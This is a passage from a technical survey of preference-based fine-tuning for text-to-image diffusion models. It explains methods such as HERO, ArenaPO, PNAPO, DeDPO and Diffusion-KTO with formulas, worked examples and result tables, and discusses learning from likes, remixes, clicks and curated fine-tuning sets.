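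Selection without a reward model has brought much smaller gains. Jarca, Hondru and colleagues (2026), in *EigDiff*, converted the images to embeddings and found the directions along which the winning images vary most. They kept pairs whose winner and loser differ strongly along those directions, plus a varied sample of others, for a total of 7,168 out of 100,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised PickScore by 0.17, compared with 0.13 for a random selection of the same size and 0.57 for the full 100,000. The full run took 14 times as many training steps, and in a longer run EigDiff eventually overtook it. Even so, the advantage over random selection was only 0.04, and PickScore was the study's only measure on its preference datasets. (Filtering can also pick out single images, as in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*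 (2025), which takes the 500 highest-scoring images in Pick-a-Pic v2 as demonstrations.)

### Asking about the model's current outputs

Stored preference pairs show only the faults of the generators that made them. D3PO instead collects judgements during training, on images the model has just produced, and uses them in a DPO-style update without a reward model. Its developers used it to correct distorted bodies and reduce unsafe content. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that D3PO needs 5,000 to 10,000 judgements per task.

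HERO reduces that number by turning each good-or-bad verdict into a graded reward. Each round has five steps:

1. The model generates a batch of images for a prompt. A person marks each one good or bad and picks the best of the good ones.
2. A small network learns an embedding in which the good images lie closer to the best image than the bad ones do.
3. Each image gets a reward equal to its cosine similarity to the best image in that embedding.
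4. A reinforcement learning method called DDPO tunes the generator, making the denoising steps that led to high-reward images more likely.
5. The next batch starts from noise close to the starting noise of the good images, with about half of it close to that of the best image.

The last step gives the person more promising images in the next round, so they judge fewer obvious failures. The embedding also replaces a conventional reward model, which Hiranaka and colleagues estimate would need more than 100,000 training examples for unfamiliar material.

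HERO used about 500 judgements per task for counting, reasoning, personal taste and unsafe content. One of its prompts was for a single blue rose in a vase, and the original model often added roses or left out the vase. To correct distorted bodies, HERO needed a quarter as many judgements as D3PO. At 18 seconds per judgement, the time assumed in the cost estimate above, 500 judgements would take two and a half hours and 5,000 would take 25 hours. A simple good-or-bad judgement may take less time.

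The person has to be available throughout training, and the model has to produce at least one good image early on for the person to select. The judgements also cover a narrow task. Hiranaka and colleagues found that the tuned model carried the desired concept over to new prompts, but 500 judgements of rose images are unlikely to improve the model's portraits.

HERO also depends heavily on one person's choice of the best image. That does little harm when the task has a right answer, such as drawing the correct number of roses. If the goal is a more attractive image, the model learns that person's taste. Hiranaka and colleagues tried rewarding similarity to the average good image instead, which would depend less on a single choice, but it worked less well. They also warn that starting more of the next batch near the best image's noise speeds up training but can reduce variety.

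### Estimating how much better the winner is

A preference label records which of two outputs an annotator preferred, but not by how much. Annotators could grade the difference, or mark separate segments of a video, but that takes more of their time. *Arena as Offline Reward* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the difference based on which generator made each image. Many datasets already include this information.

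Their method, ArenaPO, treats every labelled pair as a match between two generators. Each generator has a rating with a mean $\mu$ and an uncertainty $s$, and every match updates both, much as chess ratings change after a game. ArenaPO then treats each image's quality as a random draw from its generator's rating. Given that the winner's draw was higher, the expected gap in quality is

$$Q = m + s\,\frac{\varphi(m/s)}{\Phi(m/s)}, \qquad m = \mu_w - \mu_l, \qquad s = \sqrt{s_w^2 + s_l^2}$$

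where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. When a much stronger generator wins, the gap is close to the difference in ratings. When a weaker generator wins, the second term keeps the gap positive but small.

Training subtracts a multiple of $Q$ from the difference in implicit rewards before computing the Diffusion-DPO loss. The model therefore has to separate the two images further when the estimated gap is large. Take the earlier example, where the implicit rewards differed by 1.5 and the loss was 0.20. With ArenaPO's multiplier of 0.001 and the example's scale of 500, the amount subtracted is half of $Q$:

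| Winner | Loser | Estimated gap $Q$ | Amount subtracted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | HunyuanDiT | 4.80 | 2.40 | 1.24 |
| HunyuanDiT | SDXL | 1.97 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | VQ-Diffusion | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 and tested on HPS v2 prompts, ArenaPO raised PickScore from Diffusion-DPO's 0.2131 to 0.2184 and ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.69. Most of this gain doesn't depend on grading the pairs. When Li and colleagues used a gap of 2 for every pair, the scores were 0.2174 and 0.64, which is about four fifths of the PickScore gain and nine tenths of the ImageReward gain. All the tests used automatic measures, and the training sets were large, so the results don't show how well the method works with few labels.

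The estimated gap also depends only on the two generators and which of them won. Every win by FLUX.1-dev over HunyuanDiT gets a gap of 4.80, however close the two images are. If both images come from the same generator, as in D3PO, $m$ is zero and every pair gets the same gap, about 0.87 at a typical uncertainty.

The ratings can look wrong. On HPDv3, ArenaPO rates VQ-Diffusion above real photographs and Stable Diffusion 2 above SDXL, while the scorer that Ma and colleagues trained on HPDv3 scores SDXL far higher than Stable Diffusion 2. One possible cause is that the generators were compared against different sets of alternatives, with too few comparisons linking the groups.

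### Recording the starting noise

When developers generate an image, they can also save the random noise it started from, which is useful and takes no extra work. Diffusion-DPO adds fresh noise instead, which is the substitution Kim and colleagues object to.

The original noise is especially useful for rectified-flow models, which are flow-matching models whose paths from noise to image are nearly straight. Mixing the stored noise $x_T$ with the finished image $x_0$ along a straight line, as in flow-matching training, gives a good estimate of the model's intermediate output at each noise level. PNAPO, the method Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, uses this estimate for both images in a pair. Its loss otherwise has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's, comparing the tuned and reference models' errors in predicting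 the direction $x_T - x_0$. PNAPO also varies the scale $\beta$ with the size of the reward gap and the stage of training.

Lu and colleagues tested the two changes separately on FLUX.1-dev:

| Training method | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.95 | 30.50 | 1.175 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.97 | 30.84 | 1.185 |
| With stored noise | 23.06 | 31.08 | 1.201 |
| With varying $\beta$ | 23.00 | 30.96 | 1.197 |
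| With both | 23.19 | 31.71 | 1.217 |

Storing the noise helps on its own, and the combination helps more than the sum of the two separate gains. PNAPO also raised FLUX.1-dev's score on GenEval, an automatic test of whether the right objects appear, from 0.65 to 0.69, while Diffusion-DPO reached 0.66. PNAPO used 35 GPU hours, compared with 422 for Diffusion-DPO.

The human evidence for PNAPO is limited. Ten participants judged 20 pairs each and preferred PNAPO's images 56% of the time overall, 72% for visual appeal and 52% for prompt match. 200 judgements are too few to distinguish 52% from an even split.

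PNAPO's training labels came from HPS v2.1, not directly from people. A developer could use stored noise in the same way with a small human-labelled set, but Lu and colleagues did not test this. The developer would also have to save the noise when generating the images. Existing datasets usually contain only the finished images, so the developer would need to generate and label new ones.

### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

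A small labelled set can also help a developer use a much larger unlabelled one. The simplest approach is pseudo-labelling, in which a model predicts the missing labels and the developer treats these predictions as real labels during training. If the predictions are often wrong, the generator learns the mistakes.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, use the human labels to estimate and remove this error. Write $\ell(z)$ for the Diffusion-DPO loss on a pair with the human label $z$, and $\ell(\hat z)$ for the loss with the machine's guess. The DeDPO loss is

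$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{all pairs}}\big[\ell(\hat z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{human-labelled pairs}}\big[\ell(z) - \ell(\hat z)\big]$$

The first average is the loss over all pairs, with the machine's guesses used as labels. The second corrects it by adding the average difference between the loss with human labels and the loss with the machine's guesses, measured on the pairs people checked. If those pairs are a random sample of the whole set, the expected loss equals the loss with human labels on every pair, however poor the guesses are.

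Suppose the machine labels 5,000 pairs and is right 80% of the time, and people label 1,250 of the same pairs. People will find about 250 of the machine's mistakes, and about 750 will remain in the pairs they did not see. DeDPO gives each correction four times its normal weight so that it also makes up for three undetected mistakes.

Pham and colleagues tested this split using preferences predicted by Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model whose predictions matched human judgements on roughly 80% of pairs. They took one set of 5,000 pairs from FiFA and another from HPDv2, then measured PickScore on separate test prompts.

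| Labels | SD 1.5, FiFA | SDXL, FiFA | SD 1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, Diffusion-DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |

On the FiFA pairs, DeDPO with a quarter of the human labels (1,250) matches Diffusion-DPO with all of them. But FiFA selected these pairs using scorers trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices, so the result depends on far more than 1,250 human judgements. HPDv2 is also a weak test, because quadrupling the human labels barely changed the score, so there was little lost performance for DeDPO to recover.

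The quality of the guesses mattered for SDXL but not for Stable Diffusion 1.5. CLIP agreed with people on only about half the pairs, no better than chance. With CLIP's guesses on the FiFA pairs, DeDPO still reached 21.90 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SDXL it reached only 22.57, the same as with the 1,250 human labels alone.

Adding more machine-labelled pairs made little difference to DeDPO. With about 1,200 human labels and Stable Diffusion 1.5, its PickScore stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 as the number of machine labels grew from 3,000 to 98,000. Plain Diffusion-DPO got worse with more than about 8,000 machine labels. No people judged the images, but Pham and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare them for 200 prompts. It rated DeDPO's images better than those from the fully human-labelled version about 57% of the time and worse about 30% of the time.

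The method also needs guesses from a model that was not trained on the same human labels. If the generator trains on the human-labelled pairs and then labels its own, its guesses on the human-labelled pairs may be nearly perfect. The correction then shrinks towards zero, even though the guesses on other pairs may still be wrong.

Another version of pseudo-labelling doesn't require the unlabelled data to be in pairs, but the evidence for it comes only from language models. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) use the labelled pairs to find the reward threshold that best separates winners from losers. They label single responses above the threshold as good and those below as bad, then gradually give these labels more weight during training.

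With 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses, the language model Mistral-7B reached a win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses another language model as the judge. The best competing method reached 19.1% with ten times as many labelled pairs. The result was weaker for Llama-3-8B, which reached about 15%, while the best competing method reached 16.7%, again with ten times as many pairs.

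A single threshold for images might also fail by separating easy prompts from hard ones instead of good images from bad ones, because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

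## Using a like or dislike for each image instead of a comparison

Visitors to image-sharing sites like, download or scroll past individual images, but they rarely see two results for the same prompt side by side. Diffusion-DPO can't learn from these reactions because its loss requires a winner and a loser for each prompt. Diffusion-KTO, introduced in 2024 by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind ArenaPO), can learn from them because it requires only binary feedback, a label of good or bad on each image. It adapts Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a loss for language models named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

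### From prospect theory to a training loss

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people compare an outcome with a reference point, such as their current wealth, and react to the gain or loss. In 1992 the two proposed a formula for the perceived value $v$ of a gain or loss of size $d$, measured from the reference point:

$$v_{\text{gain}} = d^{\alpha}, \qquad v_{\text{loss}} = -\lambda\, d^{\alpha}$$

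In their experiments with monetary gambles, the median values were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. With these values, a gain of \$100 has a value of 57.5, and a loss of \$100 has a value of −129.5. This greater weight on losses is called loss aversion. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, each further dollar matters less, so a gain of \$200 has a value of 105.9, less than twice that of a \$100 gain.

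To build a training loss from this idea, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used the implicit reward as the outcome. They also replaced the power function, which is numerically unstable in training, with the logistic function $\sigma$. Write $r$ for an output's implicit reward, including the scale $\beta$, and $z_0$ for the reference point. The value of the output is

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(r - z_0) & \text{if people liked it} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(z_0 - r) & \text{if people disliked it} \end{cases}$$

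Training maximises the average value. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ both default to 1, which removes loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory. KTO keeps the reference point and a value curve that flattens far from it.

The reference point is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the tuned model and the reference model. This equals the average implicit reward of the tuned model's own outputs, so a liked output counts as a gain only when its reward is above that average. If training raises the rewards of all outputs alike, the reference point rises too and the model makes no progress.

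Computing the exact average would mean generating new outputs throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the current batch instead:

1. They pair each prompt with the output that belongs to the next prompt in the batch.
2. They average the implicit rewards of these mismatched pairs.
3. If the average is negative, they use zero.

The estimate of the reference point leaves out matching outputs because people often chose them for being unusually good or bad, which makes their rewards unrepresentative. The estimate is biased, but removing the reference point lowered a language model's score by 4.0 percentage points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and by 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

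### Applying the loss to single denoising steps

For a diffusion model, the probability of a finished image is again too expensive to compute. Li and colleagues follow D3PO, which treats each denoising step as an action with its own value. For the best possible model, this value is $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the tuned and reference models' probabilities for the step. Diffusion-KTO applies a utility function $U$ to that value:

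$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\, t}\left[ U\!\left( w(x_0) \left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)} - z_0 \right) \right) \right]$$

Here $w(x_0)$ is 1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. Training takes a labelled image, adds noise at a random level $t$ and evaluates a single step. As in Diffusion-DPO, the log-ratio becomes a difference between squared errors, which gives the implicit reward $\beta(e_{\mathrm{ref}} - e_\theta)$. The reference point is the average reward over a batch of unrelated examples, or zero if that average is negative. Diffusion-KTO also relies on stored images with added noise, so the objection to Diffusion-DPO applies to it too.

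The earlier example had implicit rewards of 1.0 for the better image and −0.5 for the worse one. Suppose a user liked the first and disliked the second, and the reference point is 0.2.

- Utility of the liked image: σ(1.0 − 0.2) = σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69
- Utility of the disliked image: σ(0.2 − (−0.5)) = σ(0.7) ≈ 0.67

Both utilities were 0.5 before tuning. Neither calculation uses the other image's reward, so the two images could come from different prompts, and a developer could train on either one alone. The only link between images is the reference point, which the whole batch shares.

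Judging each image separately also reveals a failure that Diffusion-DPO's loss does not show. That loss stayed at 0.20 when the implicit rewards fell to −1.0 and −2.5, even though the tuned model had become worse at denoising the preferred image. With a reference point of zero, Diffusion-KTO gives these images utilities of 0.27 and 0.92, so its objective, the average utility, falls from 0.68 to 0.60.

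### Three shapes for the utility function

Li and colleagues were unsure whether Kahneman and Tversky's curve was the right one for images, so they tried three curves. The curve's slope determines how strongly an image affects the weights. In the table below, $u$ is the quantity inside $U$ and is positive when the image's reward is on the correct side of the reference point.

| Utility function | Formula | Slope at $u=-3$ | Slope at $u=0$ | Slope at $u=3$ |
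|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse | $\log \sigma(u)$ | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Risk-seeking | $-\log \sigma(-u)$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Kahneman-Tversky | $\sigma(u)$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The loss-averse curve, which has the same shape as DPO's, gives the most weight to images the model still gets wrong. The risk-seeking curve does the opposite. The Kahneman-Tversky curve gives the most weight to images near the reference point and little to those at the extremes. This can help when labels are noisy, because a liked image with a very low reward may be mislabelled. But it may also be a good image that is hard to learn, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO can underfit such data. They suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more passes through the data.

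Li and colleagues compared the curves in a toy experiment in which each "image" was a point on a plane. They pretrained small diffusion models on points scattered around (0.5, 0.8) with a variance of 0.04. The liked points lay around (0.3, 0.8) and the disliked points around (0.3, 0.6), both with a variance of 0.01, so the two clouds overlapped slightly. After tuning the models, they drew 3,500 points from each.

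- The loss-averse model moved so far from the disliked points that it also left the region of the liked ones.
- The risk-seeking model behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. It produced many points in the liked region but also some in the disliked region.
- The Kahneman-Tversky model struck the best balance, staying close to the liked points while avoiding the disliked ones.

The Kahneman-Tversky curve also gave the highest PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that switching to the loss-averse curve lowered scores by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard.

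However, the loss-averse curve can work well with a different reference point. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, used it to train a language model as a classifier of good and bad responses. They also proved a connection with DPO. For a winner with reward $a$ and a loser with reward $b$,

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b}) = 1 + e^{-(a-b)} + e^{-a} + e^{b}$$

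The right-hand side is larger than $1 + e^{-(a-b)}$. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of the two single-output losses, $-\log\sigma(a)$ and $-\log\sigma(-b)$, always exceeds the DPO loss for the pair. Lowering this sum therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. In the running example, the sum is 0.79 and the DPO loss is 0.20.

Jung and colleagues tighten the limit by subtracting from every reward a baseline halfway between the average rewards for good and bad responses. The resulting method performed about as well as DPO on two text datasets, so the choice of baseline may matter as much as the choice of curve.

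### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Li and colleagues trained on images from Pick-a-Pic v2. They counted an image as desirable if it had won at least one comparison and as undesirable otherwise, which gave 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images. They drew 80% of training samples from the desirable set, so each desirable image was about 12 times as likely to be drawn as each undesirable one.

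The run probably used only a fraction of these labels. Four GPUs each processed two images per iteration for 10,000 iterations, which makes 80,000 draws unless the developers combined several batches per iteration.

Crowdworkers then compared images for 100 prompts from the HPS v2 benchmark. They preferred Diffusion-KTO to the original model 75% of the time, to supervised fine-tuning 72%, and to Diffusion-DPO 69%. The study collected 300 responses. If they were split evenly among the three comparisons, the margin of error on the 69% figure is about nine percentage points, which still leaves a clear lead over Diffusion-DPO.

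The automatic scores are less uniform. The table gives Diffusion-KTO's win rates, in per cent, on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. "Fine-tuning with tags" is a simpler way to use the same binary labels. It adds "good image" or "bad image" to each prompt and trains on all the images in the ordinary way.

| Opponent | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
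| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.0 | 85.2 | 87.2 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 54.6 |
| Fine-tuning with tags | 50.6 | 73.6 | 65.2 | 62.8 | 60.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 74.2 | 61.8 | 78.4 | 53.2 | 51.6 |

Against Diffusion-DPO, the result is nearly even on the CLIP score (53.2) and HPS v2 (51.6). The HPS v2 figure may be mislabelled, because Li and colleagues describe a clear lead on HPS v2 in their text, and the ImageReward and HPS v2 columns appear to be swapped in their table of average scores.

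*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* re-scored the released versions of both models. Diffusion-KTO was ahead on HPS v2 (27.88 against 27.22) and ImageReward (0.67 against 0.34), while the CLIP scores were almost identical (0.344 and 0.343). These results seem to support the small difference in prompt match but not the near tie on HPS v2.

The same study found that Diffusion-KTO's advantage depends on the starting model. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 500 high-scoring images raised its ImageReward to 0.762. Further training with Diffusion-KTO raised it only to 0.764, compared with 0.791 for Diffusion-DPO. The gain may have been small because Diffusion-KTO, with four fifths of its draws from desirable images, mostly teaches what ordinary fine-tuning on good images would. The settings may also have been too cautious for an already fine-tuned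 model.

### The likes came from comparisons

Li and colleagues made the labels in this experiment by splitting Pick-a-Pic's comparisons into likes and dislikes. The results show that the loss works without pairing, but the experiment didn't test it on likes and dislikes that people gave to individual images.

Split pairs are easier to learn from than real likes. Most prompts come with both good and bad images, so the two groups cover similar subjects. Users also compared two images for the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty didn't affect their choice. Finally, every image in the dataset received a judgement, while most images on a website receive no explicit reaction.

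The labels also contain errors. An excellent image that lost its only comparison to a slightly better one counts as undesirable, and a poor image that beat a worse one counts as desirable. The ratio of desirable to undesirable labels partly reflects the design of the Pick-a-Pic application, which kept the winning image on the screen, so one image could beat several others in a row. Li and colleagues tried counting an image as desirable only if it won all its comparisons, but this stricter rule worked less well.

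Two smaller experiments used labels made without human comparisons. In the first, Li and colleagues marked images with an aesthetic score of at least 7 as desirable and the rest as undesirable, and the tuned model produced more detailed and colourful images. In the second, they added red to existing images and marked the red copies as desirable and the originals as undesirable, and the model learned to produce redder images. The first experiment is closer to real binary feedback because each label depends on one image alone, but labels based on a score threshold are far more consistent than people's likes and dislikes.

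Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a more direct test on text. They kept only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a dataset of rated conversations, which removed all the pairs and 72% of the training data. GPT-4 judged the tuned model's responses better than reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are almost four points, so the safest reading is that KTO without any pairs did about as well as DPO. Li and colleagues did not report a similar test with one image per prompt.

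### Learning from what people reuse

Users of Picsart, an online image editor, can edit images that other people generated, which Picsart calls remixing. Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues (2024), in *Social Reward*, used remixes by 1.5 million users as feedback to build a dataset of 1.7 million images. A remix takes more effort than a like, so it is probably a stronger sign of interest.

For each prompt, they paired popular images with unpopular ones, and trained a scorer on the resulting 3 million pairs rather than on single verdicts. The scorer correctly predicted which image was more popular 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.6% for PickScore. When they instead trained it with binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifying single examples, accuracy was 67.0%. This suggests that comparing images for the same prompt is useful even when people never made the comparison themselves.

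Isajanyan and colleagues then used the scorer to tune Stable Diffusion 2.1. They took the highest- and lowest-scoring image for each prompt from a million user-generated images. They attached a special tag to the low-scoring images during fine-tuning and steered the model away from that tag during generation. On general prompts, the tuned model beat the original about 71% of the time on HPS v2 and ImageReward and 68% on PickScore, but only 44% on the CLIP score. People did not judge the tuned model's images.

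The fall in the CLIP score suggests that training on remixes is unlikely to make a generator follow prompts more closely. People remix an image because they can use it in their own work, for example as a background or a frame, and they may not care whether it matches someone else's prompt. On the Picsart test set, the image with the higher CLIP score was the more popular one only 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

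### Learning from clicks

Advertisers have an even larger supply of feedback, since every view of an advertisement ends in a click or no click. In *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with the online retailer JD.com on images for product advertisements. They tune a vision-language model that suggests edits, such as a simpler background or shorter text. A separate image editor, which they do not tune, makes the edits.

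The retailer showed the edited images to shoppers and gathered about 20 million views. Clicks also became comparisons, because for two edits of the same image, the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) counted as the winner. This gave 68,704 pairs.

The finished system raised the click-through rate by 6.86% relative to the original images. Plain DPO on click-based pairs raised it by 0.68%, and the earlier method from *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) raised it by 0.20%. Most of the improvement over plain DPO came from an added penalty that made the model give similar probabilities to the same suggestions regardless of their order.

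Clicks are easy to collect, but measuring a small difference between images takes many views. If the 20 million views were spread evenly over two images per pair, each image would have had about 146 views. At a click-through rate of 2%, each would have received around three clicks, so many of the labels would be due to chance. The real numbers depend on how many pairs shared an image and how the retailer distributed the views. Still, detecting a 7% relative difference between two images with click-through rates near 2% would usually take more than 100,000 views of each.

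Clicks also measure something other than visual quality. Automatic scorers ranked the edits from plain DPO above those Google's Gemini suggested, but Gemini's edits raised the click-through rate by 5.52%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better-looking images are not necessarily more effective ads.

Chatbot developers face a similar problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production system whose developers examined user signals such as thumbs-up, emoji reactions and requests for a new response. They used only two, the predicted chances that a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and only to select training examples. They call reinforcement learning on user signals an open research question.

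### Unseen images, popular images and rare likes

An image may have no likes simply because few people have seen it. Suppose 2% of viewers would like a certain image. The chance that it has no likes is 82% after 10 views and about 2% after 200. Because of this exposure bias, a developer who treats every image without likes as bad will mostly train the model to avoid images that few people saw.

Isajanyan and colleagues counted an image without remixes as unpopular only if it had passed a minimum number of views. To set that minimum, they looked at images that users had remixed and counted how many views each had before its first remix. They chose the number of views by which 99% of these images had been remixed.

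Popularity bias is harder to remove. A site may show popular images more often, which brings them more likes, and a famous creator's followers may like almost anything that creator posts. Isajanyan and colleagues avoided the second problem by using images that all appeared under one Picsart profile. They also chose unpopular images with exposure similar to that of the popular ones.

But the most active 10% of users still made about 40% of the remixes, and a single remix by any of 174 influencers was enough to make an image count as popular.

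A viewer's reaction can be ambiguous. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a language model to simulate viewers of short videos. The developers told the model in its instructions that someone who enjoys a video may save or share it without pressing the like button, and that a friendly comment may only be polite. They assumed this rather than measuring it, but it illustrates why one button captures only part of what people like.

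Likes are also rare. Only 8% of the images in the Picsart dataset counted as popular. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend adjusting the weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le 1.5$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With 8% desirable images and $\lambda_U = 1$, this puts $\lambda_D$ between 11.5 and 17.25. In one test, they discarded 90% of the desirable responses and set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, and the language model Llama-7B still did better than with DPO. If avoiding bad outputs matters more, as with toxic content, they suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight.

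Li and colleagues changed the sampling instead of the weights. They sampled desirable images 80% of the time, which is equivalent to a ratio of 4, well above the range recommended for text. They chose this share because it gave the highest PickScore, so it may not be best for a different goal or noisier labels.

### When disliked images share a subject

If users dislike most of a generator's cats because it draws them badly, a model trained on these dislikes may learn to avoid cats instead of drawing them better. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* raises this objection to Diffusion-KTO.

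If every cat image is labeled a dislike, the labels don't show which cats are better. Training still raises the denoising error on all of them, and the model can do this by getting worse at cats in general. Pairs offer some protection against this. The reward term that depends only on the prompt, $\beta \log Z(c)$, cancels within a pair, and the winner is also a cat, so training on it counteracts any general move away from cats. With a single image, the term remains, and the reference point can't account for each prompt's difficulty because it is one number for the whole batch.

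Jung and colleagues found a related failure in language models. They took most of their good responses from one type of task and most of their bad responses from another. When only a quarter of the data used prompts with both a good and a bad response, KTO made the model worse at the task that supplied most of the bad responses.

Their solution is to give each disliked example the weight

$$\frac{p(\text{like} \mid c)}{p(\text{dislike} \mid c)}$$

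where a small classifier estimates both probabilities from the prompt $c$ alone. For example, suppose a site has collected 1,000 verdicts on landscapes and 1,000 on cats:

| Subject | Likes | Dislikes | Weight of each dislike | Total weight of dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 800 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Cats | 100 | 900 | 0.11 | 100 |

After weighting, the dislikes have the same mix of subjects as the likes, so knowing that an image was disliked no longer helps much in predicting its subject. With this correction, the model improved on both types of task at every level of overlap that Jung and colleagues tested. They also simulated user feedback by treating responses with the top helpfulness score as liked and all others as disliked. Adding the weights to their shifted baseline raised the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 13.75% to 16.16%.

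The correction has not had a comparable test on images, where it would face two more problems. A subject with no likes gets a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing about it. The classifier also takes only the prompt as input, so it can't correct for attributes the prompt doesn't mention. If the disliked results for "a portrait" mostly show older people, the model could still learn to avoid older faces. Li and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about either risk, since most of their prompts had both desirable and undesirable images.

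### Extensions and more detailed labels

Later work has applied KTO to other kinds of data. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it for language models that generate text by diffusion. An automatic judge preferred the tuned model's responses 65.9% of the time on one test set and 62.3% on another. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) introduces TKTO, which applies the like or dislike to the caption instead of the image.

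Other researchers want to replace binary labels with more informative ones. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) argues that binary labels discard information about how good each image is, and trains on groups of images with numerical scores. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) labels an image's good and bad attributes separately, such as attractive lighting and a badly drawn hand in the same picture. Compared with binary preferences, these labels raised HPS from 0.292 to 0.304 but barely changed PickScore (0.2080 to 0.2083) or ImageReward (0.930 to 0.931). These are modest gains for a developer with a small budget, since the labels take much longer to collect than a like.

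## Training on good examples alone

A developer may have a collection of excellent images but no record of what people disliked. The usual method is then supervised fine-tuning, which continues ordinary denoising training on those images alone. Each image is a demonstration of what the generator should produce. This training needs no preference pairs, but someone still has to choose the demonstrations.

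### Fine-tuning on a small curated set

Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) showed in *Emu* that a few thousand images can be enough. They pretrained a text-to-image model at Meta on 1.1 billion captioned images, then fine-tuned it on 2,000. To find the 2,000, they automatically filtered billions of images down to 200,000, partly by number of likes. Trained annotators cut these to 20,000, and annotators who knew the principles of photography then chose the final 2,000.

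Annotators then compared images that the model generated from PartiPrompts, a public set of about 1,600 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning. They found the tuned model's image more attractive 82.9% of the time and the original's 15.4%. They also judged that the tuned model's image matched the prompt better in 36.7% of comparisons and the original's in 21.0%, with the rest tied. Dai and colleagues suggest this improvement in prompt matching came from the captions, which they wrote by hand for all 2,000 training images.

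Fine-tuning on just 100 images raised the model's win rate for visual appeal against SDXL from 24.8% to 60.3%. The rate was 63.2% with 1,000 images and 67.0% with 2,000. A hundred images can't teach a model much about the world, so Dai and colleagues think that a well-pretrained model can already produce beautiful images and that fine-tuning makes it do so consistently. If so, the method won't help with objects the model never learned to generate.

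Meta did not publish Emu's images. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) built an open set of 3,350 images from a pool of about 10 billion and used it to fine-tune five versions of Stable Diffusion. For each version, three annotators compared images from the tuned and original models on 500 prompts. The tuned models had win rates of 57% to 69% for beauty and 67% to 81% for richness of detail, while prompt match barely changed. Results for visible defects were mixed, and the largest model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, got worse, with a win rate of 41%.

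The choice of images mattered too. Startsev and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 3,350 images with high LAION aesthetic scores. The Alchemist versions beat these models on beauty 56% to 60% of the time.

### What fine-tuning leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the denoising error on good images, but no term in its loss raises the error on bad ones. Because probabilities add up to one, making good images more likely must make some other images less likely, but the loss doesn't determine which ones.

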